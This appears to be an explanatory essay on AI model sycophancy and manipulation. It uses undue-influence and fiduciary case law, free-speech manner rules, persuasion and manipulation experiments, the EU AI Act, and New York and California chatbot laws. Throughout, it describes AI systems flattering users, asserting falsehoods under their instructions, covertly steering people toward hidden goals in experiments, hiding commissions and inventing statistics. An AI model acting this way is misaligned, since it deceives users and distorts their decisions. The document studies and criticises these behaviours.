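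Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent models to assert something it knew to be false when its instructions required it and the harm seemed low. Praising a mediocre letter could easily seem to do little harm, so a drafter should check what the provider's instructions say about encouragement.

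Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, cites research in which models asked only "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of sycophancy changes substantially when a user phrases the same point as a question instead of an assertion. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that separates three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings and views, being vague where the user needs clear guidance, and accepting a mistaken framing of the problem. A model may improve on one kind but still do poorly on another.

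### How courts treat consent obtained through trust

The classic English case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave large sums to its head, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. About six years after leaving, she sued to recover what remained of her gifts.

The Court of Appeal found no fraud, and Miss Skinner had not taken the money for herself. The court still held that the gifts were originally open to challenge, because Miss Allcard had made them under a powerful influence and without independent advice. Miss Allcard lost because she waited too long to sue after escaping that influence. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the doctrine protects people from being "victimised by other people", not from their own folly.

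Courts distinguish actual from presumed undue influence. A person proves actual undue influence by showing that someone used improper pressure, such as threats, to obtain the transaction. Presumed undue influence relies on an inference, which the House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). Most of the appeals in that case came from wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses.

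The person challenging the transaction must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction "calls for explanation", meaning that ordinary motives do not readily account for it. The other party must then produce evidence that she decided freely, or the court may infer that he abused her trust. The law presumes trust in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient. Marriage is not one of them, and the House of Lords thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts did not ordinarily call for explanation.

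Parties usually answer an inference of undue influence with evidence of independent advice. A bank that wants to rely on a wife's guarantee should have a solicitor meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, and make clear that she has a choice. Lord Nicholls cautioned that such advice is not always enough, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence.

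Kolt and colleagues warn that legal concepts that depend on human intent may fit AI systems badly. Presumed undue influence largely avoids that problem because it does not require proof of bad intent. Miss Skinner's sincerity did not protect the gifts from challenge, and similarly, someone drafting rules for AI assistants does not have to decide whether a language model's compliments are sincere.

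### A weak business plan

Suppose Nadia wants to leave her job and open a café with £30,000 of savings. Her plan forecasts a profit of £1,500 a month but leaves out £2,100 in monthly wages for the second person the café would need, so it would lose £600 a month. She shows the plan to her assistant, which calls it brilliant and says she is clearly a natural entrepreneur.

This is not actual undue influence, because praise is not a threat. It would come closer if the assistant told her that hesitating now would prove her family right about her.

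To raise the presumption, Nadia would need to show that she trusted the assistant, because the law would not assume it. One conversation about recipes would not be enough, but a year of consulting it about her debts, her insurance and her doubts about her job might be. Trust can also make flattery more effective. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its approval.

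If the praise leads her to buy a £20 subscription, ordinary motives explain the purchase, but if she puts her savings into a café franchise that the provider sells, the transaction calls for explanation. If she signs a lease with a landlord who has never heard of the assistant, he has done nothing wrong and is entitled to rely on her signature. *Etridge* is more relevant to a lender that pays the provider for introductions. Like the banks in that case, the lender would profit from a decision that someone else had encouraged, and would have reason to check that she had made it freely.

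A court would rarely set aside a transaction because an assistant had been too complimentary. For people writing rules for assistants, the doctrine of undue influence is more useful as a guide to when an assistant needs to be more careful. The more a user relies on the assistant and the more she stands to lose, the more certain the assistant should be that she has heard the case against her plan.

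The requirement of independent advice shows how the assistant could help Nadia hear that case. It could point out the wages missing from her forecast and suggest showing the figures to an accountant or a café owner with nothing to gain from her decision. Nadia would not learn about the missing wages from a line under the answer saying "consider consulting a professional." A second opinion from the same assistant would not be independent either, because the same training produced both answers.

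However, some users have nobody else to ask. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying so. The assistant's assessment may be the only one such a user gets before spending her savings, so a recommendation to see an accountant can't replace an honest assessment of the plan.

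The provider might answer that "brilliant" is only a figure of speech. Lord Nicholls tolerated exaggeration, and thought it natural for a husband to speak too hopefully of his business. But a wife knows that her husband wants the money and can discount what he says, whereas Nadia asked the assistant for an assessment and has no reason to think that it favours her plan.

### Loyalty and who benefits

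Undue influence usually becomes an issue after a transaction, but a *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a solicitor, owes a duty of loyalty from the start. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances that create a relationship of trust. The fiduciary may not profit from that trust or let personal interests conflict with the duty unless the other person gives informed consent. The rule is so strict that in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries had to give up the profit they had made through their position, although they had acted honestly and the trust had gained too.

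A provider that advertises its assistant as a trusted adviser seems to give such an undertaking, though its terms of service will probably deny it. If the drafter borrows the duty anyway, the next question is what the provider gains when the assistant praises the café. A commission from the lender would be an obvious conflict of interest. The provider also gains if flattered users give better ratings and return more often, even when nobody is selling them anything.

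*Mothew* also shows a limit to the duty. The solicitor had carelessly given a lender false information, and Millett held that this was not disloyal, because "mere incompetence is not enough". An assistant that praises the plan because it failed to notice the missing wages has made a mistake, and the remedy is a more capable model. But if it overlooks the gap because training rewarded it for pleasing people, a more capable model might just flatter more skilfully.

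A company's loyalty is harder to judge when it rewards flattery unintentionally, but a reasonable test is how it responds after finding out. OpenAI says it misread the evidence when it released the GPT-4o update, which is closer to incompetence than disloyalty, and it withdrew the update within days. A provider that found the same pattern and kept the update because usage had risen would be putting its own interests first.

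### Whether approval counts as consent

A defender of flattery can argue that many adults would rather hear something kind than something accurate, and that they are entitled to choose it without a company's permission. This is a serious argument, and Lindley's distinction supports it, since the law does not protect people from their own folly. If Nadia writes that she has a pitch in ten minutes and wants cheering on, the assistant can cheer her on, because she knows what she asked for and will not mistake it for an assessment of the pitch.

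She has not made that choice when she asks whether the plan is any good. She likes the answer because she thinks it's true, and would like it much less if she knew almost any plan would have received the same praise. Her thumbs-up shows she enjoyed the reply, but it can't show she agreed to be misled, because she doesn't know she has been. The flattery also helped produce the approval that the provider would cite as evidence of her consent.

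*Allcard* suggests when approval should carry more weight. Miss Allcard's conduct in the convent did not count against her, but her years of inaction after she left did, because by then she was free of the influence and had access to advice. A provider could likewise ask users what they thought of an assessment some months later, once an accountant or a few customers had tested the plan. If users still valued the encouragement then, that would be much better evidence than a rating they gave in the first minute.

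If a provider trains one model on its users' combined ratings, those who enjoy flattery help decide what everyone else hears, including people who never rated anything. The passengers who liked the radio in *Pollak* had a similar effect on other riders. A setting that lets each person choose how encouraging the model is avoids this problem, as long as the provider explains that more encouragement may mean less criticism.

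### Beliefs that lead to no transaction

Suppose Nadia never opens the café but still believes she has a talent for business, and becomes impatient with a colleague who questions her figures. The doctrine of undue influence offers no remedy, because there is no gift or contract to set aside. The same was true for the participants in the experiments, who became more certain that they were right. The person most likely to lose out as a result was someone outside the conversation who was waiting for an apology.

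Treating attention as the thing transferred, so that Nadia gives the provider an hour of her time each evening that the assistant flatters her, would not easily bring her case within the doctrine. Courts that follow *DoubleClick* would not count the hour as a loss, and an hour of pleasant conversation hardly calls for explanation. Over a year the hours could add up to something that does, but so could hours spent watching a good television series, and duration alone therefore cannot show that anyone abused her trust.

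Courts have good reasons not to regulate mere beliefs. A law against encouraging people to think too well of themselves would apply to most friends and parents, and a judge would have to decide how highly Nadia ought to rate herself. This is less of a problem for a provider writing its own rules, because it need only judge its assistant's statements about a particular plan. A provider can also act earlier than a court. The steps in *Etridge* take place before anyone signs, and an assistant that learns that the café has no budget for wages can tell Nadia before she forms a firm opinion of the plan, and well before she sets up a company. If the assistant has already praised the plan, it should correct itself openly the next time she brings up the café.

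### Dishonesty or a way of holding attention

Some would say that a rule requiring the assistant to say what the evidence supports would make all of this law unnecessary. The rule would have stopped the assistant from calling a bad letter outstanding and a losing plan brilliant, without any inquiry into trust, transactions or how long the user stayed. It also fits the experiments, in which the harm came from the content of the advice.

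The reason flattery persists supports treating it as a claim on attention. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers. On this view, falsehood is only one way to win approval. A rule that checked each sentence for accuracy would not catch an assistant that deservedly praised Nadia's pricing, choice of street and menu but never mentioned the wages. Nor would it catch one that saved its warmest true remarks for the moments when she seemed about to close the app.

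A supporter of the honesty view can answer the first example, because leaving out the fact that would make the plan fail is misleading. The second example is harder, since nothing in it would mislead her about the café. It is wrong because it uses praise to keep her in the conversation, as some companion apps use guilt when people say goodbye.

The evidence that flattery keeps people coming back is weaker than the evidence that it distorts their judgement. Participants said they were more likely to return, but nobody checked whether they did, and people also return to advisers who are useful. Honesty should therefore be the main rule for what the assistant says, and it should also apply to what the assistant leaves out. The attention view is more useful for examining how the provider trains the assistant. If praise becomes more frequent when the provider rewards the assistant for return visits,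 while users' work is no better, the provider has found flattery that no single conversation would reveal.

### Warmth and deserved praise

The experiments give little support for solving the problem by making the assistant colder, which would remove the friendly phrases but leave the bad advice in place. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies as well as their content, and found that a neutral, machine-like endorsement distorted people's judgement as much as a warm and informal one.

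*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that a colder system is "a differently unsafe one", because some people's distress comes partly from not being believed. It cites research in which companion systems supported isolated users and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts. It also argues that harm usually builds up over a relationship, and that a kind sentence that comforts one person can strengthen another's delusion. The paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment, but it explains why a list of forbidden phrases would work badly.

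The assistant can be warm toward Nadia without praising her plan, because praise is a claim about her work. It can tell her that leaving a steady job is frightening and, if the conversation shows it, that she has put many evenings into the plan. It can then say that the forecast omits £2,100 a month in wages and that the café, as planned, would lose money. If she objects that she could run the place alone, the assistant should consider whether she could, and change its view if she gives it a reason. If she is disappointed, it should be gentle without changing the figures.

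An assistant should also give praise when it is deserved. If Nadia comes back a week later with smaller premises, a budget for wages and a modest profit that can withstand a bad month, the assistant should tell her that the plan is much better and name what has improved, so that she can check the claim and know what to keep if she changes the plan again. A model trained to avoid flattery might instead look for another fault to prove its independence, and she could abandon a sound business as a result.

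## Persuading without manipulating: the manner of speech and its content

Nadia's assistant quoted the rival insurers' worst reviews and left out the commission, but it did so once, quietly and in an even tone. American law on public speech mostly regulates how, when and where people speak, and rules of that kind would have allowed this recommendation. They are still useful to a drafter, because some persuasion is objectionable only in its delivery. But the drafter also needs a rule about what the assistant says.

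### Sound trucks in Trenton

A *time, place or manner rule* limits when, where or how people say something, regardless of what they say. Caputo traces the phrase in Supreme Court decisions to a 1940 case. The justices would not let a state require a licence for religious canvassing, but accepted that it could regulate the times, places and manner of soliciting in the street.

In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the idea to loudspeakers. Trenton, New Jersey, had banned from its streets any vehicle with an amplifier that emitted "loud and raucous noises". Kovacs was convicted after speaking through an amplifier on a truck near the municipal building, apparently about a labour dispute. The Court upheld his conviction five to four. Justice Reed reasoned that a passer-by can refuse a pamphlet, while someone at home or in the street is "practically helpless to escape" a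 loudspeaker. Kovacs could still spread his views by pamphlet, by newspaper or with his own voice.

Justice Frankfurter agreed, provided that the city did not choose which ideas people could express noisily. He wanted to preserve "the steadily narrowing opportunities for serenity and reflection" because he thought freedom of thought meant little without them. Justice Black dissented, pointing out that nobody had shown Kovacs's truck to be especially loud. He argued that a complete ban on loudspeakers favours people who own newspapers or can afford to advertise in them, but he would have accepted limits on volume and hours. Justice Rutledge added that nobody could tell what Kovacs had done wrong, because some of the majority read the ordinance as banning only loud amplifiers and others read it as banning all amplifiers.

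Reed treated winning a listener's attention as a separate "phase" of free speech. Caputo builds on this by distinguishing the stimulus that attracts attention from the content that follows. The stimulus takes attention before the listener can consent, so a government can restrict it without restricting the content. He also sees a paradox, because a listener can't know whether she is willing to hear something until she has started to hear it. A rule about an assistant's manner of speech can't remove that difficulty for its user, but it can limit how forcefully the assistant seeks her attention.

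### Rock music in Central Park

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Every year from 1979 to 1986, an anti-racist group held concerts with speeches and rock music at a bandshell in New York's Central Park. The sound carried to the Sheep Meadow, which the city had set aside for quiet recreation, and to the apartments beyond it. At one concert, officials cut the power and the crowd turned hostile. The city then required all performers to use the city's sound system and technician. It had considered a fixed decibel limit but rejected it because the same level affects listeners differently depending on the air temperature, the foliage and the size of the audience.

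The justices upheld the requirement by six votes to three. Under the test they applied, a time, place or manner rule is valid if it meets three conditions:

- The government can justify the rule without referring to the content of the speech.
- The rule is narrowly tailored to serve a significant governmental interest.
- The rule leaves open ample alternative channels for communicating the information.

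To show that a rule is "narrowly tailored," the government must show that it would achieve its purpose less effectively without the rule, and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The rule does not have to be the least restrictive one available. New York met this condition partly because its technician controlled the volume but followed the performers' wishes about the mix (the balance of treble, bass and instruments).

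Justice Marshall, dissenting, accused the majority of replacing constitutional scrutiny with "mandatory deference". A city can nearly always say that a broad restriction works better than a narrow one. New York could have punished people who played too loudly, and it already had a noise ordinance that it chose not to enforce. Quoting a writer's remark that "New music always sounds loud to old ears," Marshall also feared that an official at the mixing desk could censor music by turning a knob, since a complaint about noise may conceal a dislike of the music.

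The majority deferred to the city because judges are poorly placed to manage a park. A drafter has no similar reason to defer to the provider, which runs the assistant and can try out several versions of a rule, so Marshall's stricter standard is the better one to borrow. Suppose users complain that an assistant nags them about their health. Forbidding it to mention health would end the nagging, but so would a narrower rule against repeating advice that the user has already acknowledged, and everyone could still hear the advice once.

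### What a manner rule can catch

The principle worth borrowing is to limit the methods an assistant uses to seize attention without restricting the content of its arguments. The constitutional cases protect speakers from the government, so they do not stop a provider from restricting its own software's output. Leaving the content unrestricted benefits the user, who may need to hear that her café will lose money, even if she would rather not.

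Repetition, timing and volume are the easiest to regulate this way. A tester who knows nothing about insurance can record when and how often the assistant urged Nadia to switch insurers, and how often it used capitals or an alert sound. The same limits apply to good and bad advice, so the provider cannot exempt its own promotions by calling them useful.

Urgency can come from both the manner of a message and its content. A countdown clock or a red banner can hurry people regardless of the message it accompanies. A deadline is a factual claim, and an assistant that left out a real one to avoid pressuring Nadia would be doing her a disservice. The tester therefore has to check whether the deadline is real as well as how it is presented.

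A rule about the manner of speech is little help against false claims or selective evidence. A tester cannot recognise a false claim without knowing the truth, or a slanted selection without knowing what the assistant omitted. Suppose the assistant quoted bad reviews of rival insurers to Nadia but left out equally bad reviews of the one it recommended. Every sentence could be accurate, polite and said only once, and she would still be misinformed.

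Exploiting a known weakness is even harder to detect, because it depends on the listener. A travel insurance pitch that plays on Nadia's fear of a bleed may be word for word the same as one the assistant would send to anyone. Someone could tell them apart only by seeing what the assistant remembers about her and how it used that memory.

A provider therefore has to regulate what its assistant says as well as how it says it. American courts are reluctant to let governments regulate content because officials might suppress opinions they dislike. A rule against lying to users carries little of that risk, but a provider that decides which political arguments its assistant will present to millions of people has some of a censor's power. On disputed political questions, whoever drafts the assistant's rules should hold every side to the same standard of evidence.

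### When the manner is part of the message

Caputo accepts that manner and content can't always be separated. Many protests disrupt and annoy people on purpose, and the disruption is part of the message. The man in *Cohen v. California* could have worn a jacket that opposed the draft in polite words, but it would have expressed much less anger. Justice Harlan wrote in that case that "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". CUNY's *Case Summary Cohen v. California* explains that the decision protected the expression of emotion as well as ideas.

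An assistant's manner also conveys information. If Nadia types that she has a crushing pain in her chest, the assistant's first sentence should tell her to call an ambulance. Putting that advice in the fourth paragraph of a measured answer would imply that she could wait, even if the facts were the same. A rule that the assistant must always sound calm would therefore make it misleading in an emergency.

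A better rule would allow only as much urgency as the evidence supports. But the tester would then have to judge content as well as manner, because applying the rule requires knowing which symptoms are dangerous. The drafter can reduce this problem by listing the emergencies in which the assistant may interrupt, repeat itself or raise its voice, and keeping the ordinary limits in all other cases.

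These limits apply to how the assistant addresses its user, not to how it writes on the user's behalf. For example, if Nadia wants a loud, repetitive and rude leaflet opposing the closure of her son's school, the assistant can help her write it.

### What persuades people in conversation

The largest experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people mainly by supplying information rather than by pestering them, and so that rules about the manner of speech would not deal with most of the danger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with those positions on a 100-point scale, and the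 researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

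Training made more difference. The researchers built a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the assistant drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This method made the openly available models in the second experiment 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It made a small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

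Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made checkable claims that were accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average was under six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A person talking to it would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

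Falsehoods do not necessarily persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, suggests that a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones. A provider that rewards an assistant for changing minds could therefore make it less accurate without intending to. A rule against deliberate lying would not prevent this, so the drafter also needs to check the accuracy of what the assistant says when it argues.

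The results also suggest limiting the number of claims an assistant makes. In a nine-minute conversation, 22 claims would come about every 25 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. An assistant could instead give its two or three strongest reasons with their sources, add the best point on the other side, and offer more if the user wants it. The experiments did not test such a limit, and it would make the assistant less persuasive if information is what persuades people. But it would let Nadia examine the assistant's reasons, which matters more when the provider profits from her choice.

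Two papers extend these findings to stronger human opponents and to behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that leading models were more persuasive than prepared human experts with incentives to win. The effects of both the models and the experts faded substantially within months, and an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. In the earlier experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers studies of 14,779 UK adults in which models urged participants to support a cause, for instance by signing a real petition with their name and email address. According to the paper, results about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

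The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, likewise finds that in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. It describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. The experiments may overstate AI's influence in everyday life because they recruited people to have these conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to sit through a long political argument with an AI. That reluctance protects Nadia less, because she already asks her assistant for advice.

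### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers disagree about what separates manipulation from other persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning, so exploiting a bias and misrepresenting the facts both count. On this view, manipulation is wrong even when it fails. The researchers call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs when manipulation changes someone's beliefs or behavior in a way that harms them.

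The Google DeepMind team measured both in experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, while the others had instructions not to deceive.

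In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs, and both did better than the cards. In the health conversations, by contrast, the version told to manipulate was more likely to reverse people's preferences. A tester therefore cannot infer how much influence manipulative tactics had by counting them, or how an assistant changed people's minds by measuring the change. Results also differed between India and the other two countries, so findings from one country may not hold elsewhere.

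In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) put more weight on concealment. They define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the model's tactics, highlighted the wording and explained what the model was trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that objective than those of people without it.

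Labelling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People seem to need to know what the speaker wants. For Nadia, "we earn a commission if you choose this insurer" would be much more useful than a reminder that she is talking to software. But disclosure does not excuse a slanted comparison. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias still gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow it.

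The two definitions differ on open pressure. An assistant that pleads with Nadia every evening hides nothing, so it may not be manipulating her under the definition based on concealment. But it is manipulating her under the definition based on reasoning if the pleading works by wearing her down. A drafter can leave that dispute unresolved, because a limit on repetition stops the pleading whether or not it counts as manipulation.

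### The European ban

In the European Union, some manipulation is illegal whatever the provider's own rules allow. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its prohibitions concern manipulation, and each applies only if all of its elements are present.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): vulnerability |
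|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
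| Decision | Someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm to that person or another person, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 explain how to read these elements. Because either the aim or the effect is enough, a provider can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to decide, falls outside the ban.

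Nadia's insurance recommendation would probably fall outside the ban. Hiding the commission looks deceptive and may have changed her choice, but paying a little too much for insurance is hardly significant harm. This could change if the policy excluded her medical condition and left her with a ruinous hospital bill. Playing on her fear of a bleed would not fall under the second prohibition merely because she was afraid, since fear is not on its list. An assistant that steered people in serious debt towards expensive loans would come much closer to violating that prohibition.

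The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act left both prohibitions unchanged. Legislators can change such a proposal and national authorities can develop their own practice, so a drafter should check the text and decisions currently in force.

The Act is a poor standard for everyday design because it focuses on significant harm. A tester can observe an assistant's tactics before release, but harm appears only afterwards and may go unnoticed. A provider should therefore forbid manipulative tactics even when they would cause too little harm to break the law.

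### Three ways to send someone to a doctor

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant about sun cream and mentions that a mole on her shoulder has darkened and started to bleed. The assistant should encourage her to see a doctor.

An AI assistant could give a user with a changing mole reasons to see a doctor soon: the cause may be harmless, but it could be skin cancer, which is easier to treat early. It could also offer to help her book an appointment. If she says she will go after the school holidays, the assistant can explain once why waiting is unwise, and then accept her answer as it would any other refusal. If she later mentions that the mole has grown, it can raise the matter again, because she now has a new reason to go.

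The assistant could instead rely on pressure, bringing up the mole in every conversation, even when she wants a recipe, sending an alert at bedtime, and repeatedly asking who would look after her son. Everything it says may be true and relevant. Her son is a reason to see a doctor, and a friend might well mention him once. But by the fifth evening she learns nothing new from the question, and it works only by making her feel guilty or tired of hearing it. A limit on repetition would remove the pressure without removing any of the argument. It might also keep her talking about her health, since a user who is pressured like this after mentioning one symptom may not mention the next.

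Or it could tell her, once and calmly, that nine in ten moles like hers are cancerous, a figure it made up. She books an appointment. No rule about repetition, timing or volume would catch this, and the European ban probably wouldn't either, because seeing a doctor does her no significant harm. But she based her decision on false information. Suppose the true figure were 3 in 100. That would still be a good reason to see a doctor, so the assistant could have given the same advice honestly. The lie causes her days of needless dread, and if the doctor tells her the real figure, she may not believe the assistant when it later warns her against mixing ibuprofen with warfarin.

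Across a million users, the invented figure might send more people to the doctor and save some lives, as long as nobody found out. But the provider would have to decide which ends are good enough to lie for, and this provider kept quiet about the insurer's commission.

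## Writing the rules and testing an assistant against them

A provider can tell its assistant not to send alerts after 9 p.m., or not to disturb people at unreasonable hours. The first instruction is a bright-line rule, which the assistant can apply by checking the time. The second is an open standard, like "highly offensive" in the law of intrusion, and someone has to judge each case. New York and California faced the same choice in 2026 when they wrote laws for chatbots that talk to children. Drafters can learn from the wording of those laws, including its mistakes.

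### Bright lines and open standards

A bright-line rule is predictable but crude. A ban on alerts after 9 p.m. would allow an alert at a child's earlier bedtime and block a fraud alert at 11 p.m. A ban on "unreasonable" alerts can handle both cases correctly, but people will disagree about whether it covers an alert at 8:50 p.m.

A standard is also expensive to apply in court, because it takes a judge and a hearing. That matters less for an assistant, since a language model can assess the circumstances of every message before sending it. But the standard is still uncertain, because a model may apply "unreasonable" differently from one day to the next, or training may lead it to apply the word in the provider's favour. A tester can't mark a message as a failure until someone has decided what the word covers.

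Courts reduce this uncertainty by deciding cases. In a letter opposing a California bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other trade groups counted "a highly offensive intrusion" on privacy among the legal standards that companies know and can work with. They called severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" incredibly difficult to interpret. The wording of both phrases is about equally vague, but judges have been applying the first for decades.

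A provider can create its own precedents by judging a few dozen hard conversations, writing down its reasons, and giving both the judgments and the reasons to the model and the testers. This keeps the flexibility of a standard and makes testers more likely to agree about the same conversation.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's law on chatbots and minors mostly takes the form of a list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the State Assembly had passed it unanimously in June. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

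New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general assistants as well as companion apps. Customer service bots and tools for research, technical help or efficiency are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. An assistant that writes insurance letters and also discusses family quarrels would not qualify for this exemption. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

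The law bars companies from providing twelve unsafe features to users under 18. Some, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexually explicit material, need little discussion here, but four directly concern attention.

The first is any output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". The law doesn't define these words or set a threshold. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026), an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

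Another is unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. This rule would stop an assistant from telling a child doing her homework that she sounds sad. But the rule has no exception for danger. If a child never mentions a feeling but asks how to give away her pet and everything she owns, an assistant that asks whether she is all right might break the law.

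The law also bars the system from using health information or personal matters that it learned from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. This would rule out a remark about last spring's quarrel, but also a warning about a medicine the user mentioned yesterday.

The last of the four covers outputs that optimise engagement, but only if they override the system's "safety guardrails". A company whose system has no guardrail about goodbyes could argue that its pleas override nothing. Those pleas might still be illegal, because another item on the list bars emotional appeals and personal opinions.

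Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, make the company give up its profits, and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each flattering reply counted as a separate violation, forty replies could cost $1 million. A company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability, because the law voids any clause that waives it.

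### California's wording, from draft to law

California began with a narrower law, SB 243, on what it calls companion chatbots. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records the bill as completed on 13 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the later bill, summarises the main duties under SB 243. Operators must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

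SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, deletes the special duties towards known minors and replaces them with a much longer set. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), delays most of the new duties until 1 July 2027, but not the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the requirement for reminders every three hours seems to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before its replacements begin.

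SB 1119 and its Assembly companion originally protected a user's "reasonable expectation of privacy" from a "highly offensive intrusion." Both phrases matter to anyone borrowing from the law of attention. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) describes the companion bill. The Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to refer to privacy rights already protected by law, and the Senate committee's April analysis shows that they agreed.

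The phrase became law in that narrower form. It describes one of the harms that operators must assess and take reasonable steps to prevent, not a separate ban. The tort rarely covers a question about something the user disclosed herself, so this part of SB 1119 would probably not cover a remark about an old quarrel either.

The second phrase was dropped before enactment. Both bills had defined "sycophantic" replies as those that endorse what a user likes or wants, if their main purpose or effect is to increase engagement. They barred sycophancy only when it was excessive, meaning enough to impair the user's autonomy or choices. The definition was still in SB 1119 in late June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The enacted law doesn't use the word "sycophantic" and instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery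 that is disproportionate to the context".

The table compares the two states' final texts.

| Subject | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Feelings | No unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
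| Old confidences | No use of health or personal matters after twelve hours or from an earlier session | Memory of past conversations off by default, with exceptions that include safety |
| Engagement | No optimising of engagement that overrides safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often; notifications off by default |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
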